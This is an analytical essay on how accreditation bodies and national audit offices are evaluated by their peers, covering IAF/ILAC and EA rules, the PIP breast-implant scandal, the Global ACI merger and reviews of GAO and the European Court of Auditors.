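The evaluation should preferably fit into one full week. After talking privately, the team meets the body's managers, examines its offices and records, and reviews the self-assessment. Team members then split up to watch the body's assessors at work, which the rules call witnessing. A member might spend a day in a water-testing laboratory, observing how an assessor questions the staff and whether he or she notices a poorly maintained instrument.

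IAF/ILAC set the minimum amount of witnessing by main standard, meaning the international standard for one type of organisation or activity, such as ISO 15189 for medical laboratories. The team would normally witness at least one assessment under each main standard in which the body has recognition. If the risk seems low, it can leave some out, but it must cover at least half at every re-evaluation and all within two consecutive evaluations. Because evaluations come every four years, evaluators could watch a body assess a medical laboratory in 2026 and not do so again until 2034. APAC requires witnessing under every main standard at each evaluation.

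Even APAC's stricter rule can produce a very small sample, since watching one assessment per main standard is enough. Europe's 42 signatories for testing have nearly 400 testing accreditations each on average, so watching one visit to one laboratory reveals little about the rest.

The sample is also not random, because the team selects from a list of upcoming assessments supplied by the evaluated body. The assessors know that foreign colleagues are watching and have good reason to be especially careful. IAF/ILAC make staging harder by advising teams not to watch the same assessors at the same laboratory in successive evaluations.

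File review partly makes up for this, because the files record work done when no evaluator was present. The team must read a representative sample of files for every main standard. IAF/ILAC put particular weight on how the body chose its assessors and whether their expertise matched what they were assessing. For example, a chemist assessing a laboratory that tests electrical cables would be a bad sign, even if the paperwork was in order.

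The evaluators compare the body's work with a written standard, not with a known answer. An evaluator watching an assessment may notice that an assessor failed to check a laboratory's calibration records, but nobody on the team repeats the laboratory's measurements. APAC requires accredited laboratories to join its proficiency tests "where relevant and practicable". These tests compare laboratories' measurements and come closer to an outside check than anything the evaluators do.

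### From findings to a vote

On the last day, the team presents a signed summary of its findings, which nobody may change afterwards. APAC classifies each finding as either a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement, or a comment, which identifies something that meets the requirement but could be better.

For each nonconformity, the body must find the cause and extent of the problem, correct it and supply evidence. APAC normally gives the body one month to respond, and at most three. The team decides whether the response is good enough, and can return to check. The whole process, from the first evaluation activity to the final decision, should take no more than six months.

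A review group then examines the report and how the team conducted the evaluation. Its members must be independent and impartial, and in the Asia-Pacific group they may not have the same employer as the team leader. They write a summary and a recommendation for the decision-making group, made up of the arrangement's signatories or their representatives.

In Europe, evaluations go to a council with one representative from each EA member, but only signatories vote on them. The European Commission attends as an observer. APAC holds a 30-day ballot of its members. The evaluated body must abstain, and evaluators may not vote on bodies they evaluated.

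The decision-making group can approve the body for the normal four years, approve it with conditions such as an earlier re-evaluation, or defer the decision until it sees more evidence. It can also suspend or withdraw a signatory's status, either for all of its work or for one field. Under A2, a suspension lasts at most six months, though APAC allows its council to decide otherwise.

Few evaluations are likely to end in a penalty, because the body being evaluated usually fixes its faults before the vote. APAC's council may not approve anyone until the evaluators and the review group accept that every nonconformity is closed. IAF/ILAC expect that voters will rarely have to order a new evaluation of an applicant, since a report normally reaches them only after the team and the management committee agree that the applicant meets all the requirements. A high pass rate could therefore result from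 strict evaluators who find many faults and insist on repairs, or from lenient evaluators who find few.

### Guarding against favours

Accreditation bodies could trade lenient reviews, but several rules make this harder. The committee should not appoint the same team leader for two successive full evaluations of a body. At a re-evaluation, most team members should not have taken part in the previous full evaluation. The new team also receives the old report, so it can find what the previous team missed. This resembles the later audit rounds in Levine and Modica's model, except that the next round comes four years later and A2 sets no penalty for an evaluator who missed something.

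APAC also limits reciprocal reviews, the weak point in Hakimi and Amin's model. If an evaluator from body A has led an evaluation of body B within a "relatively short" period, which APAC doesn't define further, APAC's committee should avoid choosing someone from B to lead the evaluation of A. But the rule covers only team leaders, and "should" allows exceptions. A2 has no such rule.

A small pool of evaluators makes it harder to keep reviewers separate from the bodies they review. EA had 182 evaluators at the end of 2025, but only 20 were qualified team leaders, down 16% in a year, mainly through retirement. It scheduled 21 evaluations for 2026. For validation and verification, the field that includes checks on carbon emissions, it had roughly one evaluator for every two signatories.

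Because of the shortage, IAF/ILAC require each body to contribute its "fair share" of evaluators. This spreads the work and exposes staff to other countries' methods, but it also means the bodies under review employ one another's reviewers.

To be promoted, evaluators also need positive feedback from the bodies they evaluate, which A2 calls for at each step along with positive feedback from senior colleagues. A trainee becomes a team member after at least one evaluation, a team member becomes a deputy leader after at least two more, and a deputy becomes a leader after at least one more. A future team leader must therefore satisfy the evaluated bodies in at least four evaluations.

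Feedback on evaluators continues after they are promoted. IAF's *Policies and Procedures for a MLA* (2023) obliged evaluated bodies to answer a letter about the team's performance, "particularly" that of its leader. Such feedback can expose evaluators who are rude, unprepared or ignorant of the field, and the management committee has to look into the reasons for a bad report before acting on it. A2 also says that an evaluator should stick to a conclusion based on evidence "despite pressure to change". Still, a body that resents a justified nonconformity could use its feedback to damage the career of the person who found it. No public evidence shows how often this happens, or whether evaluators soften their findings to prevent it.

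Evaluators also face some pressure to agree. APAC expects the evaluated body to try to build consensus with the team about the findings. Later, if the review panel thinks the council will not clearly agree with the team's recommendations, its moderator discusses the problem with the team leader and arranges for a revised report. The revision could correct poor arguments or remove an unwelcome recommendation before the voters see it, although a team leader who disagrees with the panel can have the council settle the matter.

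Faults can also survive without collusion. Accreditation bodies train their evaluators together, follow the same standard and hold regular workshops to make their judgements more alike. This makes evaluations fairer, since a body's result should not depend on who evaluates it, but it also makes evaluators more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Suspensions and withdrawals on record

A suspended body may lose the right to advertise its status, to issue accreditation documents with the arrangement's mark and to vote on other evaluations. It may also have to inform its clients. Withdrawal ends a body's recognition, and the body can return only by applying as a newcomer. APAC normally makes it wait two years. A body can appeal either decision.

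ILAC's *Sitemap* lists news headlines back to late 2015, five of which announce the suspension of a signatory. The headlines are undated, so the dates below are estimates based on neighbouring items.

| Accreditation body | Suspended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz Republic | Winter 2015–16 | Reinstated in the second half of 2018 |
| Papua New Guinea | Mid-2017 | Status withdrawn in mid-2020 |
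| Ukraine (inspection only) | 24 March 2021 | A signatory for inspection again by 2023 |
| Nepal | 3 January 2023 | Status withdrawn in mid-2023 |
| Guatemala | 16 March 2023 | Reinstated in mid-2023 |

There may have been other suspensions, because many headlines contain only the words "Signatory Status" and a name. The first two apparently lasted years, far longer than the six months A2 now allows.

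None of the notices explains what the suspended body did wrong. ILAC's *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended* attributes the global suspension to EA's earlier suspension of the same body. ILAC's *Signatory status of AERSSC, Nepal suspended* and ILAC's *Signatory status of OGA Guatemala suspended* refer in the same way to decisions by the Asia-Pacific and Inter-American groups. A laboratory in Kathmandu could learn from this that its accreditation had lost its international standing, but not whether the cause was incompetent assessors, a missed deadline or an unpaid bill. (APAC's rules mention suspensions for non-payment.)

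All five bodies come from relatively small or poor economies. They may have had fewer staff and less experience, which would make serious faults more likely. Alternatively, the other signatories may find it easier to suspend a body that supplies few evaluators and represents little trade. Five cases without published reasons are not enough to show which explanation is right.

EA terminated Belarus's membership and its status under the European agreement in May 2023, the most visible departure from the agreement. EA's *MLA Report 2023* (2024) gives no reason. The decision did not result from a scheduled re-evaluation, because EA had planned one for December and cancelled it. The number of testing accreditations under the agreement fell by 12% that year, from 18,962 to 16,621, a drop EA attributes to Belarus's exit.

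Penalties of this kind fall heavily on laboratories that may have done nothing wrong. If an accreditation body loses its status, its clients' certificates lose international recognition, and exporters may have to pay for new tests. Voters who would otherwise penalise a careless body might hesitate because doing so would harm hundreds of its clients.

### How often evaluators find serious faults

EA carried out 108 evaluations between 2019 and 2025 and recorded one suspension, in 2021. Judging by the date, this must be the Ukrainian case, which concerned only inspection. EA therefore did not fully suspend any accreditation body in that period.

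UKAS treats its own clients very differently. Its *Sanctions* lists 19 total suspensions and 3 total withdrawals from April to June 2026. UKAS has far more clients than EA has signatories, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. EA suspended one of its roughly 44 signatories in seven years, a rate of one suspension per 308 years of membership. If that quarter was typical, UKAS suspends 76 organisations a year, and it would need over 23,000 clients for its rate to be as low. That is about two-thirds of all the accreditations under the European agreement.

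The gap has several possible explanations. Accreditation bodies may be more reliable than the organisations they accredit, since quality control is their job. They may correct their faults faster because so much depends on their status. Or they may be more reluctant to suspend one another than UKAS is to suspend a client that will never evaluate it. A single European suspension in the period is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations, but the last is what one would expect if reviewers fear retaliation.

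EA also uses milder measures. It scheduled a follow-up evaluation of Croatia's body and two progress reports on Iceland's inspection work for 2025. Outside the normal schedule, it carried out "extraordinary" evaluations of the bodies of Cyprus and Hungary in 2023 and Montenegro in 2026. EA does not say why. These evaluations need not be signs of trouble, since a change in a body's management or finances can also justify an early visit.

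European evaluators reported 93 nonconformities in 2023 and 106 in 2025, or between six and seven per evaluation in both years. EA does not break these figures down by severity, so forgetting to update a form could count the same as sending unqualified assessors to hospital laboratories.

No published study appears to have measured how often peer evaluations find or miss serious faults. Confidentiality is the main obstacle. Everything evaluators learn about an accreditation body is confidential, and so is their report. The body can ask the management committee to release its report to specific parties, who must also keep it confidential. APAC's evaluators must dispose of the body's documents within 31 days of the council's decision.

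The public usually learns only the outcome of an evaluation. EA's *Decisions by the MAC for ESYD the Greek NAB*, for example, announces that Greece's accreditation body remains a signatory and lists the fields concerned. Governments can learn somewhat more, because the Commission attends the council's meetings and EA encourages accreditation bodies to invite national authorities to observe their evaluations.

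Secrecy protects the commercial information about laboratories in the files, and a body may be more open about its weaknesses if competitors and journalists will not read about them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking, after a scandal, whether evaluators had seen, missed or agreed to overlook the fault involved. EA could publish the number of serious nonconformities each year without naming any body, but its annual reports give only the total.

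## Who evaluates the evaluators at the top of the accreditation system

When accreditation bodies vote on one of their members, outsiders see little of the evidence. How much outsiders can trust the vote depends on the regional group that ran the evaluation. Six of these groups cover Africa, the Americas, the Arab countries, Asia and the Pacific, Europe, and southern Africa. One global arrangement above them promotes acceptance of results from more than 70,000 testing and calibration laboratories, by BIPM's count.

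The global organisation normally evaluates regional groups rather than national accreditation bodies, and then accepts every body that those groups have approved. Behrens and Wloka explain in *How IAF and ILAC manage the recognition of Regional Accreditation Groups* that evaluating every member would be an enormous logistical task, and that regional groups can examine their members more thoroughly. According to ILAC, a body that cannot join a recognised regional group may apply directly.

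### How outsiders evaluate a region

IAF/ILAC A1, a 2023 document, sets the rules for evaluating a regional group. The evaluation team has at least two members, who come from other regions or from bodies that belong to no regional group. All members work in accreditation and have evaluated accreditation bodies before. The leader must have led at least three such evaluations.

The team first reviews the region's documents. For a re-evaluation, it then spends about two days at the region's secretariat, watches at least two of the region's evaluations and observes how the region makes its decisions. For example, a Brazilian observer might watch a Danish evaluator, who is watching a Greek assessor question a laboratory's staff.

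Two evaluations are a very small sample. EA's 108 evaluations between 2019 and 2025 average about 62 per four-year cycle, so a team that watched two would see roughly 3% of them. The team also chooses which two to watch "in consultation with" the region, but A1 advises each team to avoid the evaluators and accreditation bodies that the previous team saw.

The region has eight weeks to respond to a finding and, in a re-evaluation, twelve weeks to produce the first evidence of corrections. If it disputes a finding, the team leader decides how the report will treat the dispute. The signatories of the global arrangement then vote, excluding the region's members and anyone who took part in the evaluation. Their options range from a four-year renewal to suspension or withdrawal, much the same as for a single accreditation body.

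The penalties for a region are either mild or severe. During a suspension, accreditation bodies that the region has already approved keep their global status, and only newly approved ones don't receive it. If the region loses its recognition, all its accreditation bodies lose their place in the global arrangement. In Europe, that would affect 44 accreditation bodies and more than 35,000 accreditations. The global organisation would also have to re-evaluate those bodies itself, which is the work it created the regional system to avoid. Voters therefore have strong reasons not to withdraw a large region's recognition, even if its evaluations are poor.

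Reciprocity is also hard to avoid with only six regions. A1 requires each region to supply a "fair share" of the evaluators, in proportion to its membership, and each team should draw on several regions. Over a few cycles, most regions will have sent people to evaluate most of the others. Hakimi and Amin's result about units that test each other suggests that such reciprocity weakens the system, but A1 has no rule against it. As at lower levels, the evaluated region also comments on each evaluator's performance.

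### The re-evaluations of 2024 to 2026

All six regions came up for re-evaluation within about two years. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* gives this schedule:

| Regional group | Start or planned date |
|---|---|
| Arab countries (ARAC) | Started September 2024 |
| Africa (AFRAC) | February 2025 |
| Asia-Pacific (APAC) | June 2025 |
| Southern Africa (SADCA) | August 2025, its first re-evaluation |
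| Americas (IAAC) | September 2025 |
| Europe (EA) | July 2026 |

The schedule does not include findings. A1 keeps evaluation reports confidential, although a region can show its own report to interested parties in confidence after the secretariat has removed the names of evaluators and accreditation bodies. In mid-2026, EA still expected its re-evaluation in the second half of the year. It had asked the team to also consider a new field, the accreditation of biobanks, which store biological samples.

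Global ACI replaced ILAC and IAF in the middle of this round. In October 2025, its members voted to admit the regions with whatever approvals ILAC and IAF had on record at the end of that year, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (Global ACI, 2025). This avoided a gap in recognition, but the new organisation took over its predecessors' judgements of the regions without first making its own.

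### One global body instead of two

ILAC dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection, and IAF with certification. In 2019 they agreed to form a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. It took over both arrangements on 1 January 2026. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) promises less duplication and more consistent rules, but the merger leaves the regional groups and the method of peer evaluation in place. ILAC reported that 103 full members and all six regions joined at the October 2025 meeting.

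In September 2025, the members of European co-operation for Accreditation approved an application to join the new body but asked for two changes to its constitution. They wanted to delete a clause that allowed it to "engage in trade", and they did not want it to impose requirements that conflicted with national or regional law. If the new body refused, they would reconsider their membership.

Germany waited longer. Its accreditation body, DAkkS, sent only observers to the April 2026 meeting in Prague. The federal economics ministry would decide whether to join once the new organisation had met EA's demands in full (DAkkS, 2026). By May, a draft constitution gave national law precedence and barred Global ACI from competing in the market, according to European Accreditation's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026), and the members were to vote on it on 18 June. In September, Global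 ACI (2026) announced that DAkkS had joined, which suggests that the changes went through.

Other changes since January have been mostly administrative. The old ILAC and IAF marks can stay on certificates until about 2029. Global ACI (2026) reports that on 26 October members approved a strategy for 2026 to 2028.

### Nobody evaluates the global body

ILAC's secretariat described the whole system in OECD's *ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a questionnaire it completed in about 2021. Regional bodies evaluate accreditation bodies, ILAC and IAF evaluate the regional bodies, and an audit covers the secretariat's administration of the arrangement. Such an audit can show whether the secretariat kept its records and met its deadlines, but not whether the evaluations would catch an incompetent accreditation body. The secretariat named no outside organisation that evaluates ILAC's decisions,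 and Global ACI has announced none since the merger.

The hierarchy is circular because the national accreditation bodies being evaluated are also the signatories that make the decisions at the top, and the evaluators are their employees. Someone in Britain who doubts UKAS can look to EA, which oversees its peer evaluation. If they also doubt EA, they can look to the global arrangement, where UKAS is one of the voters, although it cannot vote on its own region. Each step up brings in people from further away, but they all belong to the same profession.

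### European law as a support

In the European Union, Regulation 765/2008 provides the outside support. It requires each member state to appoint a single non-profit national accreditation body, which may not compete with other accreditation bodies or with the organisations it accredits. A laboratory must normally apply to the body in its own country, so it cannot choose a more lenient one elsewhere. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes accreditation under this law as control "carried out in the public domain and not as a commercial activity". This helps explain why EA objected to a global body that could engage in trade.

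The regulation also makes peer evaluation compulsory. If a national body has not passed peer evaluation for an activity, laboratories and certifiers in that field may seek accreditation abroad, so it can lose clients. EA must publish the outcome of each evaluation and send it to the member states and the European Commission. The Commission recognises EA as the organiser of the system and can end its agreement with EA after giving notice.

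Every national accreditation body in the EU therefore answers to its own government, which must monitor it and correct any failings. However, under the regulation, governments must take the "utmost account" of peer evaluation when they do this. That is sensible, because few ministries know enough to judge an accreditation body unaided, but it means that a ministry may miss a fault if the peers miss it.

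This law is under revision. The Commission planned to merge it with the rules on market surveillance and standardisation in a European Product Act. The Commission expected to adopt a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 (European Parliament, 2026).

### Acceptance by regulators and buyers elsewhere

No comparable law supports the global arrangement as a whole. According to DAkkS, it can lead to mutual recognition only if governments refer to it in law or private schemes refer to it in contracts. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, offers a model clause that would require test results and certificates to come from organisations accredited by a signatory of the arrangement.

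The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has a rule for toys that relies on the global accreditation arrangement, but it could in principle replace that rule if accredited laboratories kept passing dangerous toys. The EU declines to rely on the arrangement in its carbon border rules and accepts only European accreditation for emissions verifiers. Refusing to rely on the arrangement gives governments, as outsiders, real power over the accreditation profession.

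Regulators and buyers know little about the work they are accepting, because the evaluation reports are confidential. A regulator is most likely to lose confidence in accreditation when a product fails, and by then the harm has happened. A regulator that stopped relying on accreditation would also need a replacement, and most don't have the staff to inspect laboratories around the world.

### The implants that passed eight visits

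The EU changed who checks the certifiers of medical devices after certification failed. This system is separate from accreditation, since the certifiers are designated by a national health authority, which may not be an accreditation body. But it faces the same problem, because a certifier checks the manufacturer, a national authority checks the certifier, and every other member state has to accept the result.

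The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland checked its quality system. Alerted by an unusual number of ruptures, French inspectors found in March 2010 that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

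According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

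The court held that the law placed no general duty on certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. Certifiers had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, so the case does not show that TÜV Rheinland would have missed an honest mistake. The case is more useful for judging the German authority responsible for the certifier, which had not stopped years of announced visits without a product test. Under the rules of the time, the authority might have found nothing to object to. Inspectors from another country, using the same rules, might not have objected either, in which case both would have shared an error built into the standard itself.

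Other certifiers had problems too. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and sought approval for an artificial hip modelled on one that had been withdrawn as unsafe. Like Ann in Rahman's restaurant, the journalists already knew the right answer, which was to reject the hip. Some European certifiers were willing to help it onto the market.

### Joint assessments after PIP

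The EU began sending joint teams to certifiers in 2013, at first by voluntary agreement and then under a new regulation. Officials from two other member states and the Commission joined the national authority when it assessed a certifier. In a 2014 review of its response to the scandal, the Commission reported weaknesses in certifiers that national authorities had already approved, including gaps in staff expertise and in the review of clinical evidence. The number of certifiers for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017, though the joint teams did not cause the whole decline, because some certifiers left the market for other reasons.

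The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made joint assessment permanent. A Commission representative coordinates a team of normally three experts, and the other two come from countries other than the certifier's own. The team examines the application and visits the certifier with the national authority. A committee of all the member states then makes a recommendation. The national authority still makes the decision, but the Commission or another member state can object. If a certifier later fails to meet the requirements and its government does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the certifier's designation.

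The regulation combines peer evaluation with participation by a higher body, the Commission. The foreign experts know the work, but their own country's certifiers will one day face a similar visit, whereas the Commission's representative has no certifiers to protect. The regulation also requires national authorities to review each other, again with the Commission's involvement.

It also requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. This may matter more, because a chemical test of PIP's gel would have exposed the fraud no matter who was supervising TÜV Rheinland.

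### Scholars on peers and layers

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin gave the best-known defence of peer review as a form of accountability in *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of how the EU governs. Ordinarily, a superior sets a goal and checks whether a subordinate has reached it. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that this fails when the superior does not know enough to set a precise goal, and that peer review can then take its place without needing a superior who knows best. Each participant has to explain its choices to others who are tackling the same problem in different ways, and the comparison exposes poor explanations. The participants use what they learn to revise the goals and rules.

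Other scholars see a growing series of controls. Allison Loconto and Lawrence Busch (2010) describe a "tripartite standards regime" in which standard-setting, certification and accreditation depend on one another. A certifier checks the producer because people doubt the producer, and an accreditation body checks the certifier for the same reason. In *Hyper-organized eco-labels* (2018), Ingrid Gustafsson and Kristina Tamm Hallström study how such layers build up behind environmental labels. On their account, each organisation meant to create trust needs another to make it trustworthy. With so many organisations involved, it also becomes harder to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong.

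The theory of layers fits most of the accreditation system. Every level from the laboratory to the global arrangement exists because somebody had reason to doubt the level below, and the EU responded to PIP by adding more reviewers. But the theory does not explain why people stop adding layers. When ILAC and IAF merged, nobody created an evaluator for the new organisation, and regulators kept accepting its members' work. They seem to have needed a single recognised list of competent bodies more than proof that the top of the system worked.

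Sabel and Zeitlin are right that peers can hold one another to account in some ways. European evaluators report six or seven nonconformities per evaluation, which the evaluated bodies have to correct, and a ministry would probably overlook some of them. But Sabel and Zeitlin's argument depends on reviewers who do things differently and can compare the results. Accreditation bodies follow one standard and train their evaluators to judge alike, so they lose much of that advantage. They also explain themselves mainly to colleagues, in confidential reports.

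In the dispute over Global ACI's constitution, members forced a change in the organisation above them without appealing to any superior, but EA's bargaining power did not come from peer review. EA could threaten to stay out because European law would have kept its own system running, and a ministry controlled Germany's decision. Sabel and Zeitlin allow for this kind of outside pressure. They expect public authorities to push reluctant parties into cooperating by threatening them with something worse, which they call a "penalty default". Within the EU, Regulation 765 applies similar pressure by letting clients go abroad when their national body has not passed peer evaluation.

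No authority in the global arrangement has that power over all its members. Regulators could apply some of the pressure by withholding acceptance unless they see the regional evaluation reports, which A1 already allows a region to share in confidence.

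## Peer reviews among national audit offices

A government can supervise its national accreditation body, but it cannot safely supervise its national audit office, because that office audits the government. A minister with the power to correct the auditors' work could delete a finding that the ministry had wasted money.

The worldwide association of national audit offices is the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI). According to INTOSAI's *Lessons Learnt Peer Reviews on Independence* (2016), its members agreed in 1977 that an office can do its job only if it is independent of the bodies it audits and protected from outside influence. Among other things, the government should not be able to dismiss the head of the office at will, withhold documents or decide what the office publishes.

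A parliament is a more suitable supervisor of an audit office, but few of its members could tell whether an auditor had tested enough invoices. Auditors from another country could, and they have no stake in how the government spends its money. Some audit offices therefore invite foreign colleagues to evaluate them, an arrangement they call peer review.

### A review on the office's own terms

INTOSAI first adopted guidance on these reviews in 2010. The current version, INTOSAI's *Peer Review Guidelines* (2019), also known as GUID 1900, is advice and not a binding rule. It leaves most decisions to the office under review:

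| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The office considers why it wants a review | The office, unless a law or standard requires one |
| Reviewers | The office approaches one or more other audit offices, up to two years ahead | The office, though the others can decline |
| Scope | Both sides sign an agreement on subjects, standards, access, costs and timetable | Both sides, starting from what the office wants |
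| Fieldwork | The team reads documents, interviews people and sometimes examines audit files | The team, within the agreement |
| Report | The team sends a draft, considers the office's comments and writes a final version | The team |
| Publication | INTOSAI recommends it | The office |
| Follow-up | The office can act on the advice and ask the team to return | The office |

INTOSAI advises offices to consider whether potential reviewers are independent, since a reviewer that has funded or advised the office might have a conflict of interest. It also advises two offices not to take turns reviewing each other, though nobody enforces the advice. Avoiding such reciprocal reviews is consistent with Hakimi and Amin's result that reciprocal testing makes faults harder to locate.

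Peer reviewers require less evidence than auditors do. If a ministry tells an auditor that it checks every payment, the auditor will normally test some payments. INTOSAI does not expect reviewers to do such tests unless the review agreement provides for them. Reviewers can rely on interviews without formally confirming what they hear, though INTOSAI suggests that both people sign the notes. A review does not normally judge the quality of individual audits or vouch for their conclusions. An office with excellent manuals could therefore receive a good review despite having missed a major fraud.

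These terms suit an office that wants help with a known weakness, because it can invite experts in that area, speak openly to them and decide later how much of their advice to take. They also suit an office that only wants praise, since it can put forward its strongest department and publish the report only if it is favourable. INTOSAI recognises that an office hoping for reassurance may not welcome criticism, "particularly if the report is to be published".

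If audit offices published only favourable reports, the public could not tell whether reviewers had criticised one office in ten or nine in ten. An office can remove this doubt by promising, in the agreement it signs before the review team arrives, to publish whatever the team writes.

### Nine foreign auditors at the GAO

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress and had about 3,370 staff in 2022. Nine auditors from Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden, led by a Norwegian, reviewed its work for that year. They published their conclusions in GAO's *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices* (2023).

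US auditing standards require GAO to undergo such reviews. The team did far more than INTOSAI's guideline calls for. Team members visited GAO twice, for two weeks each time, and interviewed staff, managers and congressional aides. They examined the files of three financial audits and 24 performance audits, which assess whether government programmes work and give value for money. This sample covered about 4% of the 694 audit products GAO issued that year. For three of the performance audits, the team also examined the evidence behind the main findings.

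The team used its judgement to pick these audits, so that they covered different parts of GAO and different levels of risk. Because the sample was not random, nobody can use it to calculate how many of GAO's other audits have faults.

The team gave GAO a "pass" and made suggestions in three areas. It wanted GAO to tell Congress more about when it would start work it had accepted. It also found that some reports were less clear than others about the standards GAO had used to judge an agency.

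The remaining suggestion concerned the audit of the federal government's consolidated accounts. GAO normally has one senior official direct an audit and sign the report, while another independently reviews the main judgements. Here, GAO's chief accountant both carried out the independent review and signed the report. This could raise doubts about the review's independence, but the team did not object to the arrangement. It suggested that GAO better document the roles and the reasons for them, and consider whether its guidance needed to be clearer.

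The reviewers also checked what GAO had done about seven suggestions left over from the reviews for 2013 and 2016. Most of these were about communication, and none was about an audit that had reached the wrong conclusion. GAO had hired more specialists in writing and graphics, added four writing courses and asked outsiders to comment on its reports, and the team accepted that it had done enough on all seven. These changes probably made GAO's reports easier to read.

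GAO has often had the same reviewers. Norway's audit office prepared the report for 2010, according to an archived copy of GAO's *Peer Review*. GAO's *2013 Peer Review Results Final Report* shows that Norway signed the agreement for that year on the team's behalf. Norway also belonged to a Canadian-led team described in Accounting Today's *GAO Gets Clean Peer Review Opinion*. Repeat reviewers know the office well and can see whether it has kept its promises. But they may find it harder to criticise people they have worked with for over a decade, or to admit that they missed something last time.

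### Four reviews of the European Court of Auditors

The European Court of Auditors audits the EU's spending and, despite its name, is an audit office. Foreign colleagues have reviewed it four times:

| Report | Reviewers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Austria, Canada, Norway, Portugal | How the Court manages its audits |
| 2014 | Germany, France, Sweden | Performance audits |
| 2020 | Estonia, Denmark, the Netherlands, United States | The Court's 2018–2020 strategy |
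| 2025 | Switzerland, Canada, Slovenia, Sweden | Three themes agreed with the Court |

The latest team made 14 recommendations, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Peer review of the European Court of Auditors* (2025). The team's full report, available in French from the Court, covers the Court's use of data, its relations with the bodies it audits, and its audits of money that the EU pays out for results, such as the €650 billion pandemic recovery fund, the main example. The team held over 100 interviews. To study relations with audited bodies, it examined five of the 29 special reports that the Court published in 2023, one from each audit chamber.

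Some officials at the European Commission, which runs the recovery fund, complained that the Court had started auditing the fund too early. People at the European Parliament and in some member states disagreed. The reviewers sided with the Court, partly because its early findings had given the Commission suggestions for running the rest of the programme. This is a good argument for using foreign peers as reviewers, because Commission officials might have delayed those audits if the Commission had been the Court's superior.

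The reviewers were more critical of how the Court used data. They thought its 2021–2025 plan was sound, but found that data analysis was still not fully part of its audits. They blamed limited resources, an apparent lack of support from managers, and difficulty getting data from audited bodies. They based this conclusion on a survey of the Court's auditors, whose answers they compared with those of auditors in Canada, Sweden and Switzerland. The comparison usefully supplements interviews, although only 43% of the Court's auditors responded.

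In another survey of the Court's auditors, most respondents thought that audited bodies did not have too much influence over the Court's findings. But the response rate was 26%, and the survey could not show whether the respondents were right.

The Court's president, Tony Murphy, welcomed the report in May 2025 and promised to streamline some of the procedures it criticised. Earlier reviews suggest such promises have some value. According to Public Finance Focus' *European auditors urged to improve value-for-money examinations* (2014), reviewers found in 2014 that the Court had systematically followed up the advice from 2008. The reviewers also told it to produce better and more timely performance audits. The Court has since made major efforts to speed up its work, yet the 2025 team still recommended shortening the stages in which audited bodies comment on a draft.

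The Court picks its own reviewers. The European Court of Auditors' *International Peer Review* (2020) records that it invited the third team in September 2018. The choice of Switzerland to lead the fourth team is harder to reconcile with INTOSAI's advice against reciprocal reviews, because the Court had reviewed the Swiss office in 2015. The Swiss Federal Audit Office had requested that review and described its conclusions as positive. The Swiss began their review of the Court eight years later, together with three other offices, so a deliberate exchange of favours seems unlikely. Still, staff at an office that has received a good review may feel some gratitude.

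### Reviewing independence in seven countries

Between January and April 2016, INTOSAI organised reviews of the audit offices of Albania, Bhutan, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Trinidad and Tobago, Tunisia and Vanuatu. Each review examined whether the office was independent enough to do its job. Twenty auditors from the Austrian Court of Audit took part, along with six from other countries, including Ghana, Japan and Brazil. Austria's development agency paid a substantial part of the cost.

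Every team used the same questionnaire and standards, so INTOSAI could compare the offices, which is difficult when each office sets its own questions. Austria's auditors also had less reason to be lenient, because the offices they visited were not going to review them in turn.

Most of the lessons were practical. A typical team had three Austrians and one auditor from the region, who understood local conditions and made the reviewed office more willing to accept advice. Open questions revealed more than yes-or-no questions, since reviewers could learn little about how a government behaves from a law that guarantees independence. Two weeks on site were enough, but the one team limited to a week for security reasons struggled to reach the same depth. One office's main contact was on holiday until the last day, and one regional reviewer contributed nothing to the report.

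INTOSAI notes that strengthening an audit office's independence can require new legislation. Foreign auditors reviewing the office can report that a law leaves it exposed to pressure, but only the country's own politicians can change that law, and some of them may benefit from the pressure.

### Compulsory reviews and grades in the United States

US government auditors who follow the national auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, must have an external peer review at least every three years, according to AmeriCorps OIG's *Peer Reviews*. The rule covers GAO and the audit staff of inspectors general, who look for waste and fraud inside federal agencies. Reviewers give a grade of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail, according to the National Endowment for the Arts' *External Peer Reviews*. Private US accounting firms have also reviewed one another.

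Inspectors general have much less control over their reviews than offices that follow INTOSAI's guideline. They belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), whose audit committee draws up a three-year schedule. According to CIGIE, the schedule lists which office will conduct each review and which conducted the previous one. The committee can therefore see when a pairing would repeat. A 2010 law also requires inspectors general to report the results to Congress, so they cannot hide a bad grade from it.

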